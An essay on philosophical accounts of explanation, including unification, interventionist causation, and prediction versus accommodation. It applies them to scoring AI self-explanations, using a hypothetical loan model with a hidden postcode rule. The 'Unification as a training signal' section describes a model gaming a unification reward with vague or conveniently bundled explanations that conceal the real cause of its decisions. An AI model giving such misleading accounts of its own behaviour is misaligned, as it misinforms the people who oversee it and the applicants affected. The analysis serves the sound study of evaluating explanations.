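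Schurz replies that he never meant unification to define explanation. He treats "explanation" as a concept like "bird". Typical birds have wings and fly, and typical explanations make a fact expectable, give its causes and unify it with other facts. Most scientific explanations do all three. Salmon describes a helium balloon that drifted forward in an aircraft cabin as the plane accelerated for take-off. One explanation is that air piles up at the back of the cabin and pushes the lighter balloon forward. Another is Einstein's principle that acceleration is equivalent to gravity, so that the balloon "rises" towards the front. Salmon considered both legitimate. Schurz's account may well match how people use the word, but it doesn't help a developer who needs a score, because training would lead a model towards explanations that have some of the three features and lack others.

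### Unification in bits

Probability theory offers a way to measure unification without deciding what counts as one law. Myrvold, in *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification*, proposed that a theory unifies phenomena when it makes them informative about each other. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, built a similar quantity into a general account of what people value in explanations. They call it co-explanation. For facts x₁ to xₙ and an explanation E, it is

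log₂ [ P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / ( P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E) ) ]

The numerator is the probability of all the facts together if E is true, and the denominator is what that probability would be if the facts were unrelated. The logarithm is base 2, so the result is in bits. The table shows the calculation for four explanations of the same two facts.

| What the explanation implies | Each fact alone | Both together | Co-explanation | Log₂ probability of both |
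|---|---|---|---|---|
| The facts are unrelated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 bits | −2 |
| They tend to occur together | 0.5 | 0.4 | log₂ 1.6 ≈ 0.68 bits | −1.32 |
| One hidden cause makes them always occur together | 0.5 | 0.5 | log₂ 2 = 1 bit | −1 |
| Both are certain | 1 | 1 | 0 bits | 0 |

The last column is the sum of co-explanation and descriptiveness, Wojtowicz and DeDeo's term for how well the explanation predicts each fact by itself. The bottom row has the best total but no co-explanation, because when an explanation makes every fact certain, learning one fact can't help predict another.

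They reserve "unification" for the co-explanation one would expect on average *if the explanation were true*. One can calculate this without looking at any facts, so a false explanation can score as high as a true one, as with Lipton's loveliness. The hidden cause in the third row adds nothing to the score by being a cause, since any explanation with the same probabilities would get the same bit. Myrvold (2016) argues in *On the Evidential Import of Unification* that evidence supports a hypothesis more when the hypothesis makes the facts informative about each other, but that tracing them to a common origin adds no further support.

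### Why conspiracy theories do well

Suppose ten odd things happen in a week, each with a probability of one half. If they are unrelated, the probability of all ten is 1 in 1,024. If instead a secret group arranges either all ten or none, with equal chances, each event still has a probability of one half, but so do all ten together. The evidence therefore favours the plot by 512 to 1, or 9 bits of co-explanation, and each additional odd event doubles the ratio.

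A sensible person still rejects the plot if she initially thought it less than 1/512 as probable as coincidence. The plot requires members, motives and secrecy, all of which make it less probable. Each awkward fact also calls for another participant or cover-up, and an addition that halves the theory's probability cancels the one bit of evidence the fact contributed. Wojtowicz and DeDeo suggest that believers in conspiracies put too much weight on co-explanation and too little on simplicity. They point out that unification differs from simplicity, because a theory can connect everything while requiring many hidden causes. They also note that some conspiracies turn out to be real.

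The believer chose the ten oddities afterwards from thousands of ordinary events, which gives him another advantage that the formula doesn't account for. This is related to what statisticians call overfitting.

However, people don't always like unifying explanations. In an experiment that Wojtowicz and DeDeo describe, participants considered why a woman painted her nails in the shower. They tended to prefer the more intuitive explanation, that she was afraid of spilling polish on an antique rug, to the explanation that she was obsessive-compulsive, though the second would connect her behaviour with much else.

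### Description length

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) applied these measures to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internals cause its behaviour. The field needed a way to choose between explanations because two groups had studied models trained on the same algorithmic task and produced explanations that both looked valid but contradicted each other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Explanatory Virtues Framework collects properties that they take to be signs of truth, including co-explanation, unification, simplicity, success on new data and an appeal to general laws.

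Simplicity can be measured in three ways. One is to count the entities an explanation mentions, but the result depends on what is treated as an entity. Another is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that could generate the explanation, but no general procedure can calculate this length. The most practical measure is description length, the number of bits needed to write the explanation down for someone with given background knowledge.

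Unification favours whichever explanation of the loan model, B or C, gives the shorter total description. Suppose B (the income rule) takes 50 bits to write and C (the income rule plus the listed postcodes) takes 150. To reproduce the model's decisions on 1,000 past applications, a reader needs the explanation and a list of the decisions it gets wrong. Identifying one application out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits. If the postcodes alone led to 20 refusals, B takes 50 + 200 = 250 bits and C takes 150, so C is shorter. If they led to only 5, B takes 100 bits and is shorter than C. The shortest description then lists the postcode refusals as unexplained exceptions, although the postcode rule caused all of them and is the part of the model's behaviour that a regulator would most want to know about.

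A complete record of a network's calculations has the opposite flaw. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that it is accurate and causal, but it doesn't compress anything or connect any input to another.

### Explanations that are hard to vary

The physicist David Deutsch has a related test, which is whether the details of an explanation can be changed without changing its predictions. He illustrates it with the seasons. In the Greek myth, the world grows cold each year because the goddess Demeter is sad when her daughter Persephone has to visit Hades. The myth falsely implies that winter comes everywhere at once. Its more serious fault is that a storyteller could replace Demeter with another god, or her sadness with anger, and keep the same predictions. The tilt of the earth's axis can't be varied in this way, because changing the tilt changes the predicted seasons, including their reversal in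 the southern hemisphere. Explanation A of the loan model resembles the myth, because "the applicant's whole financial picture" could become "the applicant's character and prospects" without changing what anyone would expect.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi express the test as a formula:

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E)

Acc(E) is the probability that the explanation gives to the known facts, and k(E) is its complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if hv is at a local maximum, meaning no small edit to its wording gives a higher value. If k is description length, this is the loan calculation with the sign reversed. The first term falls with each bit of corrections, and the second lowers hv as the explanation itself gets longer.

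The formula correctly classes the myth as easy to vary, because deleting Hades shortens the story without making it less accurate, so the myth was not at a maximum. But further deletions eventually leave "it gets cold once a year", which presumably no small edit improves, so the formula would class that sentence as hard to vary even though it explains nothing. The formula also uses only the facts available when someone made the explanation, whereas Deutsch's idea, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi present it, concerns success on new facts as well. Finally, the result depends on the choice of k, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard the right measure of simplicity for interpretability as an open question.

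### Unification as a training signal

Interpretability researchers already use simplicity in training, though not for explanations in words. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to reproduce a larger network's internal activity accurately by combining a few features at a time from a large dictionary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that measuring simplicity by description length instead of the number of features used solved several problems, including a tendency to split one feature into many. But they also cite evidence that training for accuracy and simplicity can produce features that help reproduce the activity yet have little effect on what the larger network does.

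A more encouraging precedent is Compact Proofs, a method that uses an explanation of a network to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The explanation scores well if the bound is close to the true accuracy and the proof takes little computation to check. Gross and colleagues found in 2024 that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds and shorter proofs, so the score did track faithfulness in that setting. However, the method requires formal explanations, and getting informative bounds for much larger networks is an unsolved problem.

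A developer could estimate co-explanation for a self-explanation in ordinary language by using a simulator, a second model that predicts the first model's outputs from the explanation. The simulator would first give a probability for each of, say, 20 loan decisions separately. It would then go through them again, seeing the true result of each decision before predicting the next. The product of the second set of probabilities is the formula's numerator, and the product of the first set is its denominator. This takes 40 predictions per explanation, which is practical for small batches.

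The result would be a bad reward. Explanation C lets the simulator predict every decision with certainty, so its co-explanation is zero. Suppose the model explains, "I hold everyone to the same standard, which is either very strict or very lenient", and all 20 decisions are refusals. The simulator initially gives each decision a 50% probability, then becomes nearly certain of the rest after one refusal. This explanation scores about 19 bits because it omits information that C includes. The developer can prevent this by rewarding the total probability of the decisions, but then she is using the prediction standard, and unification adds only a penalty for length.

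She could instead ask an AI judge to count assumptions and conclusions, as Friedman and Kitcher wanted. The easiest way for a model to score well would then be to give one broad motive for everything, such as "I try to lend responsibly". Each decision needs another premise about what responsibility required in that case, just as each event needed a new guess about what God wanted, so the motive only seems to cover every decision with a single assumption. Schurz's method would count those premises, but only if the judge noticed that they were missing. Demanding more specific explanations would not be enough either. Schurz observes that one can make the divine pattern more stringent by adding "provided He has white hair", and a model can add equally irrelevant detail to its motive.

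Convenient categories are harder to detect. The loan model's explanation could be that it refuses "high-risk applicants", a category that combines two rules by covering anyone who has a low income or lives in a listed postcode. Wojtowicz and DeDeo acknowledge that their measures depend on the categories in use. If doctors recorded temperature minus blood oxygen instead of each separately, some of an explanation's co-explanation would become descriptiveness, and the sum of the two would stay the same. A developer could require the model to define its terms and count the length of the definitions as part of the explanation's length. But "high-risk" is an ordinary phrase, so a judge would probably not notice that it needed a definition.

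A reward for unification would also push a model towards giving a single explanation even when its behaviour has unrelated causes. Suppose the model learned its income rule from records of unpaid loans and its postcode rule from the decisions of prejudiced staff. The faithful explanation would have two unrelated parts, like the explanations of the red rose and the red hydrant, and would score lower than "it estimates the risk of default". How often language models' behaviour has unrelated causes is an empirical question. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite evidence that models reuse one kind of component, the induction head, for many tasks, but also mixed results on whether different models learn the same mechanisms.

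## Whether explaining and predicting are the same thing

Explaining an event and predicting it are not always the same reasoning. People can predict rain from a barometer that doesn't cause it, and a doctor can explain an illness she would never have predicted. Many philosophers of science in the 1940s and 1950s believed that explanation and prediction were the same reasoning done at different times, but most had given up this view by the late 1960s. If the view were true, the prediction standard would need no further defence. Later philosophers tried to work out which predictions an explanation should support.

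### The deductive-nomological model

Hempel and Oppenheim treated an explanation as an argument, with the circumstances and laws of the explanans as its premises and the explanandum as its conclusion. A sound explanation meets four conditions:

- the conclusion follows logically from the premises;
- the premises include general laws, and the conclusion would not follow without them;
- observation or experiment could test the premises;
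- the premises are true.

Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological model, "nomological" meaning roughly "lawful". A law has to be more than a true generalization. Hempel noted in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965) that it also supports inferences about cases that never occurred. For example, we can infer from a gas law that a gas would have expanded if someone had heated it at constant pressure. But even if every member of the Rotary club is bald, we can't infer that a man who never joined would have been bald if he had. Hempel never found a definition of "law" that satisfied him.

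His best illustration is the pump. Galileo had wondered why pumps could not lift water more than about 34 feet. Torricelli explained that the weight of the air pushes the water up the pipe until the column presses down as hard as the air does. Mercury is about 14 times as heavy as water, so the same premises imply that the air can hold up only about 2.4 feet of mercury (34/14). Torricelli tested this and found it was right. The premises also imply that the column should be shorter at high altitudes, where there is less air above. Pascal's brother-in-law confirmed this by carrying a column of mercury up a mountain.

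Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that explanation and prediction have the same form and differ only in what people know first. People explain an event when they know it has happened and look for premises that imply it, and they predict it when they derive it from the premises in advance. An explanation is therefore fully adequate only if its premises could have been used to predict the event. "The car overturned because a tyre burst" doesn't meet this requirement, so they counted it as incomplete. Explanation C of the loan model does meet it, since the postcode rule and an applicant's address together imply that she will be refused.

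This view became known as the symmetry thesis, and Hempel later divided it into two claims. He defended the first, that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, but left open the second, that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation.

### Predicting without explaining

A falling barometer means that rain is likely, but it is a very poor explanation of the weather, as the philosopher Heather Douglas points out in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* (2009). If the link between the barometer and rain is a law, anyone can still deduce the rain from the reading in the form the model requires.

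Hempel discussed a similar case, the small white Koplik spots that appear inside the cheeks before the other symptoms of measles. A doctor can predict a fever from the spots, but they don't explain it. Hempel suggested that the connection might not be a strict law, because injecting a little of the virus into the cheek might produce the spots without the full disease. The same reply works for the barometer, since pumping the air out of a case around it would lower the reading on a sunny day. Both replies depend on what would happen if someone produced the sign artificially. Hempel used this idea only to question whether the generalization was a law, but Woodward later based an account of explanation on it.

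The reply doesn't work for the flagpole, because the laws of light and geometry have no exceptions it could use. Hempel (1962), in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, credits the example to his colleague Bromberger. An observer on level ground, 80 feet from a pole, sees its top at an angle of 45 degrees. The pole's height is the distance times the tangent of the angle, or 80 × 1 = 80 feet. The version Kitcher tried to solve uses the pole's shadow instead of an observer, and the calculation is the same. The calculation always gives the right height, but the pole is 80 feet high because someone decided to build it that high.

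Hempel agreed. He rejected the suggestion that people can control the angle by changing the height but not the reverse, because someone who changes the angle by lengthening the pole has trivially changed the height too. He concluded that ordinary usage provides no clear test of which deductions count as explanations.

Irrelevant premises can also yield accurate predictions without explaining the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats Salmon's example of John Jones, a man who regularly takes birth control pills and doesn't get pregnant. No man who takes the pills gets pregnant, so we can reliably predict that Jones won't, but the pills aren't the reason.

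In *The Theory of Everything* (1996), the opening chapter of a book on physics and knowledge, David Deutsch imagines that an alien scientist gives us an oracle that predicts the result of any possible experiment but never explains them. If engineers submit a design for a spaceship, the oracle might predict that the ship will explode on take-off, but it can't design a better one or tell them how to prevent the explosion.

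One objection is that the engineers could use the oracle to find an explanation, by resubmitting the design with one part changed each time until they found the part responsible. Deutsch accepts that the oracle would be useful for such experiments, but argues that it would replace experiments and not theories. He adds that the physical world is already such an oracle, since it gives the result of any experiment that people manage to perform. A bank with a copy of its loan model is in the same position. It can find out the decision on any application by running the copy, and still not know that postcodes affect the decision.

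Deutsch grants that a perfect weather oracle might satisfy people almost as well as a theory would. But real forecasts are imperfect, and knowing the reasons behind them helps people decide how much to rely on them. A forecast of wind calls for more precautions if the forecaster expects a distant hurricane than if she expects a nearby area of high pressure. Deutsch (2016) later argued that no prediction can be entirely without explanation, because a testable theory must at least explain which other factors would spoil the test.

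### Explaining without predicting

Michael Scriven's best-known counterexample challenges the claim that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction. Paresis is a brain disease that only people with syphilis develop, and only a small percentage of them do. A doctor can explain a patient's paresis by his earlier syphilis, but if she had known only about the syphilis, she should have predicted that he would not get paresis.

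Hempel replied that syphilis doesn't explain the paresis by itself. Only people with a ticket can win the Irish sweepstakes, but having bought a ticket doesn't explain why a particular man won. His reply is persuasive if the doctor is asking why this patient developed paresis when most people with syphilis don't. If she is asking why he has paresis and his neighbour, who never had syphilis, doesn't, then syphilis is a good answer, even though paresis was still unlikely once he had syphilis.

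Salmon went further and held that people can explain improbable outcomes as well as probable ones. Suppose that penicillin gives a patient only a 20% chance of recovering quickly from a throat infection. On Salmon's view, the treatment, the type of infection and the probabilities would explain a quick recovery, and the same facts would explain the lack of one. Salmon accepted this consequence, though he knew that many people would find it odd.

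Scriven also described a man who killed his wife out of jealousy. Others might have known that he was jealous, but only the killing showed that he was jealous enough to kill. Hempel answered that the symmetry thesis is conditional, so it requires only that someone who had known the strength of the jealousy beforehand could have predicted the killing. He called explanations like this self-evidencing, because the event they explain is an essential part of the evidence for one of their premises.

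The answer is logically correct, but it makes the thesis very easy to satisfy. Anyone can turn a bad explanation into a potential prediction by adding that the supposed cause was strong enough. If the loan model's explanation for a refusal was that the applicant's savings were "too low for approval", a reader who knew this in advance could have predicted the refusal, but only because "too low for approval" already implies it. Hempel admitted that a self-evidencing explanation may have little support, but it can also have a lot. Dark lines in a star's light may be the only evidence that its atmosphere contains helium, but they are very strong evidence if the accepted physics implies that only helium could produce them.

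Evolution seemed to be a whole science that explained without predicting. Stephen Toulmin pointed out that no scientist had ever used Darwin's theory to predict a new species. Hempel separated the story of evolution from the theory of mutation and natural selection. The story that dinosaurs appeared and later died out describes what happened without explaining it. To explain the extinction, a biologist needs the theory plus many facts about the dinosaurs' environment and competitors. With enough of these facts, she could show that extinction was probable, and she could have predicted it with the same probability if she had been there at the time. Hempel thought people credit the theory with explaining far more of evolution's details than it does.

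Scriven's other objection was that people explain things without knowing any laws. "My knee hit the table and knocked over the ink" seems to explain the stain on the carpet. Hempel thought that someone who says this tacitly claims that some law connects the two events, even if they can't state it. Similarly, an experienced gardener can judge the area of a circular flower bed without knowing the formula, but the formula still applies. The dispute matters for self-explanations, which often take the form "I refused this because of that". The reader has to supply the general rule before she can predict anything else from such an explanation.

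### What would have happened otherwise

James Woodward's account begins with causes. In *Flagpoles anyone?* (2022), he says that X causes Y if someone could intervene to change X, and Y would change under some such intervention. An intervention on X is a manipulation that affects Y, if at all, only through its effect on X. Nobody has to carry out the intervention, because the definition concerns what would happen if someone did.

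According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023), an explanation on this account needs a true causal generalization and the actual value of the cause, from which the effect follows. These requirements resemble Hempel's model. But the generalization must also give the correct effect for other values of the cause, so that we can use it to answer what Woodward calls "what-if-things-had-been-different questions".

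The barometer fails at this point, and the test takes three steps:

1. Find a way to change the reading that could affect the rain only through the reading, such as turning the needle by hand. Waiting for the weather to move the needle won't do, because the change in air pressure could affect the rain directly.
2. Ask whether the rain would change. It would not, so the reading doesn't cause the rain.
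3. Do the same for air pressure. Lowering the pressure over a region would change the chance of rain (and the reading), so the pressure belongs in the explanation.

Suppose the sun is at 45 degrees and the flagpole and its shadow are both 80 feet long. The shadow's length is the pole's height divided by the tangent of the sun's angle.

| Change | Shadow | Pole |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 feet | 80 feet |
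| Saw 20 feet off the pole | 60 feet | 60 feet |
| Replace the sun with a distant lamp at 60 degrees | 46 feet | 80 feet |
| Shine a light on the last 20 feet of the shadow | 60 feet | 80 feet |

The formula correctly predicts how the shadow responds to changes in the pole and in the angle of the light. Someone who thought that the shadow determined the height would expect the change in angle to shorten the pole, but it does not. This also answers Hempel's objection, because lengthening the pole to change the angle is not an intervention on the angle. It changes the height directly rather than through the angle.

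Likewise, the birth control pills don't explain why Jones isn't pregnant, since he would still not be pregnant if he stopped taking them. In the paresis case, the doctor cannot predict which people with syphilis will develop paresis, but she can predict that someone who never catches syphilis will not, so syphilis is a cause. Hempel was still right that the explanation is incomplete, because the patient's paresis doesn't follow from his syphilis.

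Woodward's account therefore requires an explanation to predict the effects of changes. A rule can predict well and still fail this test if it relies on something that merely accompanies the cause. Suppose that everyone in the listed postcodes has a phone number beginning with the same code. "The model refuses applicants with that phone code" would then predict past refusals as accurately as the postcode rule does. But an applicant who believed it might change her number and apply again, and the model would refuse her again. Researchers who test AI self-explanations on altered inputs rely on the same idea.

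Explanations can also be better or worse by this test, because some generalizations hold under a wider range of changes than others. Hooke's law correctly gives the force of a spring under moderate stretching but fails if the spring is stretched until it breaks. Newton's law of gravitation holds under a far wider range of changes in mass and distance, but it also fails in extreme conditions.

Woodward admits that intervention is a causal notion, so his definition won't satisfy anyone who wants to know what causal direction ultimately is. He looks for further features of the world that support causal direction, such as statistical independence. The sun's angle changes all day while the pole's height stays the same, so the two vary independently, whereas the shadow's length depends on both. Elliott and Lange (2021), in *Running it up the flagpole to see if anyone salutes*, doubt that such independence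 is the basis of causal direction, because any connection between the two is contingent at best. The circularity matters little to someone who only wants to test an explanation, since she can turn a barometer's needle and watch the sky without first defining causation.

A more practical limit is that some explanations aren't causal. Douglas takes an example from Lipton, in which someone throws a bundle of sticks into the air and photographs them. More sticks are near the horizontal than near the vertical, because there are more ways for a stick to be near the horizontal. This is a good explanation, but no obvious intervention would test it. Woodward's account isn't meant to cover such cases. This limit matters less for self-explanations, which are supposed to report causes.

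### Douglas's case for prediction

Douglas argues that when philosophers abandoned the symmetry thesis, they wrongly abandoned prediction along with it. When Hempel reprinted the 1948 paper in 1965, he cut a paragraph saying that explanation matters because of its "potential predictive force", which lets people anticipate new events and to some extent control them. For the next forty years, philosophers proposed theories of explanation based on laws, causes, unification and mechanisms, mostly without asking how those theories helped people predict.

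In Douglas's view, an explanation is a tool for thinking of new predictions, which people can then use to test the explanation. The symmetry thesis was too strict because it required an explanation to predict the very event it explained. Douglas requires only that the explanation lead to *other* predictions, and these need not follow by strict deduction. She defines a prediction as a claim about something the predictor doesn't yet know, even if it lies in the past. Evolutionary theory therefore predicts which fossils should turn up in rocks of a given age, that no human fossils should turn up alongside a Tyrannosaurus, and how similar the genes of different species should be.

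Kipling's story of how the leopard got its spots fails this test. Nobody can tell from it whether other animals should gain spots, and any prediction drawn from it soon fails. The story has the same weakness as the easily varied myths Deutsch criticizes. Douglas also uses prediction to answer Trout's worry that the feeling of understanding is unreliable. Scientists can enjoy the feeling as long as they then test what the explanation implies. She thinks Lipton was wrong to treat an explanation's loveliness as a sign of its truth. A lovely explanation is worth pursuing because it is specific enough to test. "Something in the planet's conditions is changing" is a very likely explanation of rising temperatures, but an explanation based on greenhouse gases gives scientists much more to check.

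Douglas's proposal is a good account of why scientists want explanations, but it is too lenient as a test. The barometer rule produces a new, usually successful prediction every day, so the requirement to generate successful predictions doesn't exclude it, even though Douglas counts it as a bad explanation. To exclude it, she needs something like Woodward's restriction to the effects of changes.

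Her test also measures the skill of the person who makes predictions from the explanation. Uranus departed from the path that astronomers had calculated from Newton's laws because they had left out a planet, Neptune. Mercury also departed from its calculated path, but in that case the laws needed replacing. A failed prediction therefore shows that something in the reasoning was wrong, but not whether the fault lay in the explanation or in what the predictor added to it.

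### Right predictions from an incomplete explanation

Correct predictions about changes are still good evidence for an explanation, because a wrong account of the causes usually leads to a wrong prediction about some change. For example, someone relying on explanation B of the loan model would wrongly expect a pay rise to get an applicant from a listed postcode accepted. The evidence is stronger if another person chooses the changes, and stronger still if the explanation was fixed before anyone saw the results.

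But predicting well under changes does not make something an explanation. Deutsch's oracle could predict the result of every intervention Woodward might propose and still explain nothing. So could an enormous table listing the decision for every possible application form. Neither gives a rule connecting the decisions to their causes, and someone with the table would have to find the rule herself.

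An explanation can also pass every test anyone can run and still leave out the real cause. Suppose another bank's model looks up the burglary rate for each applicant's area, instead of using a list of postcodes, and refuses her if the rate is above a certain level. An explanation that lists the affected postcodes would correctly predict the decision after any change to the application form. It would fail only if someone changed the burglary figures, which an applicant cannot do. How much a successful test supports an explanation therefore depends on which parts of the system the tester can change, and most people who use a language model can change only what they type into it.

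## Predictions made in advance against fits found afterwards

When an explanation fits the facts, it may matter whether its author already knew those facts. In the nineteenth century, William Whewell argued that a theory cannot correctly predict a surprising result by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impressed "the ignorant vulgar" but deserved no special weight from scientists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) follows the dispute to the present. The dispute bears directly on self-explanations, because a model usually produces its answer before its explanation.

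### Two ways of fitting the evidence

A theory accommodates evidence if someone designed it to fit that evidence, and predicts the evidence if it fits without having been designed to. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, prefers this definition to an older one based on whether the theory or the evidence came first. Astronomers knew about an oddity in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it with general relativity. If Einstein didn't use the oddity to construct the theory, as many philosophers believe, then the theory predicted it even though the observations came first.

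Predictivism is the view that evidence supports a theory more when the theory predicted it than when the theory was fitted to it afterwards. Strong predictivists think that prediction itself adds support. Weak predictivists think that prediction is a sign of some other good feature, such as a reliable method, so someone who could observe that feature directly would not need to know whether the theory predicted the evidence.

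A few philosophers went further and held that accommodated evidence gives no support at all. Ronald Giere argued that facts used to build a theory could not have refuted it. Deborah Mayo's counterexample is a teacher who calculates her class's average test score from the students' marks. The teacher's hypothesis about the average is built entirely from the data, yet it could hardly be better supported. Dellsén adds that, on Giere's view, if a scientist improved a successful theory by modifying it to fit one more result, the new version would lose all the support the old results had given the original, because it was designed to fit them too.

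### Maher's coin

Maher (1988), *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, gives the best-known argument for weak predictivism. Someone tosses an apparently normal coin 99 times and gets a random-looking series of heads and tails. One person, the accommodator, sees the results, repeats them, and adds that the hundredth toss will be heads. Another person, the predictor, writes down all 100 results before the first toss, including heads for the hundredth, and gets the first 99 right. Both now hold the same theory about the 100 tosses, supported by the same 99 results. Yet the people Maher asked put the probability of heads on the hundredth toss at about one half in the accommodator's case and near one in the predictor's.

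In simplified form, the argument has these premises:

1. Each person's method is either perfectly reliable or no better than guessing.
2. Nobody knows for certain which it is.
3. A guesser has the same chance of being right about the hundredth toss whether or not he has seen the others.
4. The fact that the experimenter showed someone the results is not itself evidence about that person's method.
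5. Someone who has seen the 99 results will state them correctly whatever his method.
6. Someone who has not seen them will certainly state them correctly if his method is reliable, but will do so by guessing only once in 2⁹⁹ attempts.

By premise 5, the accommodator's fit was equally likely under either method, so it tells us nothing about which one he has. By premise 6, the predictor's fit was enormously more likely under a reliable method. If *r* is the probability we gave to a reliable method at the start, then after *n* correct predictions it becomes

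r / ( r + (1 − r) / 2ⁿ )

Even if we began by thinking that only one person in a billion could predict coin tosses, 99 successes would make it almost certain that we had found one. After only ten correct predictions, with *r* at 1 in 1,000, the chance that the predictor has a reliable method is about 51%, and the chance that her next call is right is about 75%. The chance that the accommodator's next call is right stays at about 50%.

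Maher later showed that the argument works without the first premise if it uses degrees of reliability. Other premises are harder to drop. If we already knew that both people were guessing, the predictor's success would be luck, and her next prediction would be no more likely to be right than the accommodator's. Maher also imagines an experimenter who tosses the coin 100 times in advance and reveals the first 99 results only if the last was heads. In that case, if both people say the last toss was heads, only the accommodator is right.

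Marc Lange changed the example so that the 99 results strictly alternate between heads and tails. Almost everyone then expects the pattern to continue, and it hardly matters who foresaw it. Lange concluded that the original case depends on an arbitrary conjunction, a term he used following Nelson Goodman for a set of claims in which evidence for one does not support the others, such as "the sun contains helium and 17 is a prime number". A random-looking list of tosses seems to be one. When somebody correctly predicts 99 of them, we suspect that something connects the tosses, so the successes begin to support the last item on the list.

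### What goes wrong when people fit theories to known facts

Maher's argument gives a reason to trust the predictor, but other explanations give reasons to distrust the accommodator. Lipton's is that the accommodator may have fudged the theory to make it fit. For example, chemists once believed that burning substances gave off a material called phlogiston. When some substances were found to gain weight as they burned, some defenders proposed that phlogiston had negative weight. This fitted the measurements but clashed with their other beliefs about matter. Lipton argued that people are bad at judging whether a theory is contrived, especially when it is their own. Knowing that the author had to make a theory fit is therefore useful evidence of a defect that may be hard to see by examining the theory alone.

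Overfitting is a more exact version of the same fault. Measurements contain random errors, so a true theory almost never fits them perfectly. A curve with enough adjustable numbers, or parameters, can pass through nearly every point, but it is then following the errors too, and the errors will be different next time. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike showed in 1973 how to estimate, under certain conditions, how well a model will predict new data from the same source:

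score = log-likelihood − number of parameters

The log-likelihood is the natural logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting version of the model assigns to the data. Suppose a scientist fits a straight line and a wavy curve to the same measurements.

| Model | Log-likelihood | Parameters | Akaike score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | −12 | 2 | −14 |
| Wavy curve | −8 | 8 | −16 |

The curve fits better, making the data about 55 (e⁴) times as probable as the line does. But its six extra parameters raise the log-likelihood by only 4, so the line should predict better. The curve would need a log-likelihood of −6 to tie with the line. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's hard-to-vary formula has the same form as the one used here, but this one comes with a proof of what its result estimates.

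Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, used this score to work out when prediction matters. Penny Predictor forms her theory from the first part of some data and accurately predicts the rest. Annie Accommodator sees all the data before she forms hers. If they arrive at the same theory, or if we can calculate both scores, Penny's theory deserves no extra credit for having predicted some of the data. If we know neither the theories nor how they were formed, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit, whereas Annie could have achieved her good fit by overfitting. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when it includes no protection against overfitting.

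In *State of the field*, Douglas and Magnus (2013) point out that this covers a narrow kind of inference, from scattered measurements to the pattern behind them. Most scientific theories are not curves, and it is unclear what would count as a parameter in the theory of natural selection.

People can also overfit by searching through many possible correlations. Mayo discusses an old study that compared many kinds of infant training, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail biting, and found several high correlations. If someone tests 200 unrelated pairs at the usual 5% threshold, about ten will pass by luck. A researcher who then proposes a theory about weaning and nail biting can fit the data, but she would have found some correlation to explain even if infant training had no effect on later traits.

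### The objection that dates cannot matter

John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and that this reason makes the hypothesis stronger. Without such a reason, a correct guess is no stronger for having been made first. Colin Howson gave the point a mathematical form. Suppose two theories each start with a probability of 20%. The first implies a certain experimental result. The second has an adjustable constant with ten equally likely values, only one of which gives that result. The version of the second theory with the right constant therefore started at 2%, and after the experiment the first theory is ten times as probable as that version. The calculation doesn't depend on which theory came first or what data its author had seen.

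Many philosophers have also argued that how strongly evidence supports a theory depends only on the content of the theory and the evidence. Maher accepts this, but replies that our evidence can include the fact that somebody predicted the results. Paul Horwich maintained that this fact adds nothing, because when we learn that a theory was made to fit the data, we learn nothing relevant to its truth except that it fits. Maher answers that Horwich has simply restated the view he set out to defend. The coin example seems to support Maher, since whether the tosses were predicted in advance plainly does change what we should expect.

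Robin Collins attacked a different argument, that only a theory's truth could explain why it fits data it was not built on. He argued that what a theory implies is a matter of logic, which neither its truth nor its origin explains. Roger White replied that we need to explain why the theorist *chose* a theory that fits. If an archer hits a target, we credit her aim, unless we learn that somebody painted the target around the arrow. Likewise, if a theorist designed her theory to fit the data, that explains why it fits, but if she didn't, she was either lucky or good at finding the truth.

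These objections seriously weaken strong predictivism but barely affect weak predictivism. Even Collins accepted that we can learn something about a theory's structure from knowing that it predicted its data.

### What scientists have done in practice

In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the 62 elements in his table so that similar properties recurred at intervals, and described three unknown elements that would fill gaps in it. Chemists were sceptical of such patterns. One had asked John Newlands, who had proposed an earlier one, whether he had tried putting the elements in alphabetical order. By 1886 others had discovered all three of Mendeleev's missing elements: gallium, scandium and germanium. According to Maher, confidence in the remaining predictions rose sharply after gallium was found. One element added to 62 is far too little new data to explain that rise, so chemists must have been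 impressed that Mendeleev had predicted gallium in advance.

The historical record is less clear. The historian Stephen Brush found that textbooks cited Mendeleev's periodic table more often as its predictions came true. Eric Scerri and John Worrall answered that many of those textbooks don't mention the predictions, and neither does the citation for the Davy Medal that the Royal Society gave Mendeleev in 1882. Eric Barnes replied that people don't always state what persuaded them. A review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls this reply glib and says he could have checked whether the Royal Society mentioned predictions when they were clearly the reason it awarded the medal.

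Brush concluded that physicists gave general relativity no extra credit for predicting the bending of starlight before it was observed, though the theory looks like an even better case for predictivism. Einstein had calculated that the sun would bend passing starlight by 1.75 arcseconds, and astronomers confirmed this during the eclipse of 1919. Brush concluded the same about Hannes Alfvén's theories of electrically charged gas in space and about the revival of the big bang theory. Douglas and Magnus note that such cases are hard to interpret because a theory that makes a striking prediction often also fits old data elegantly.

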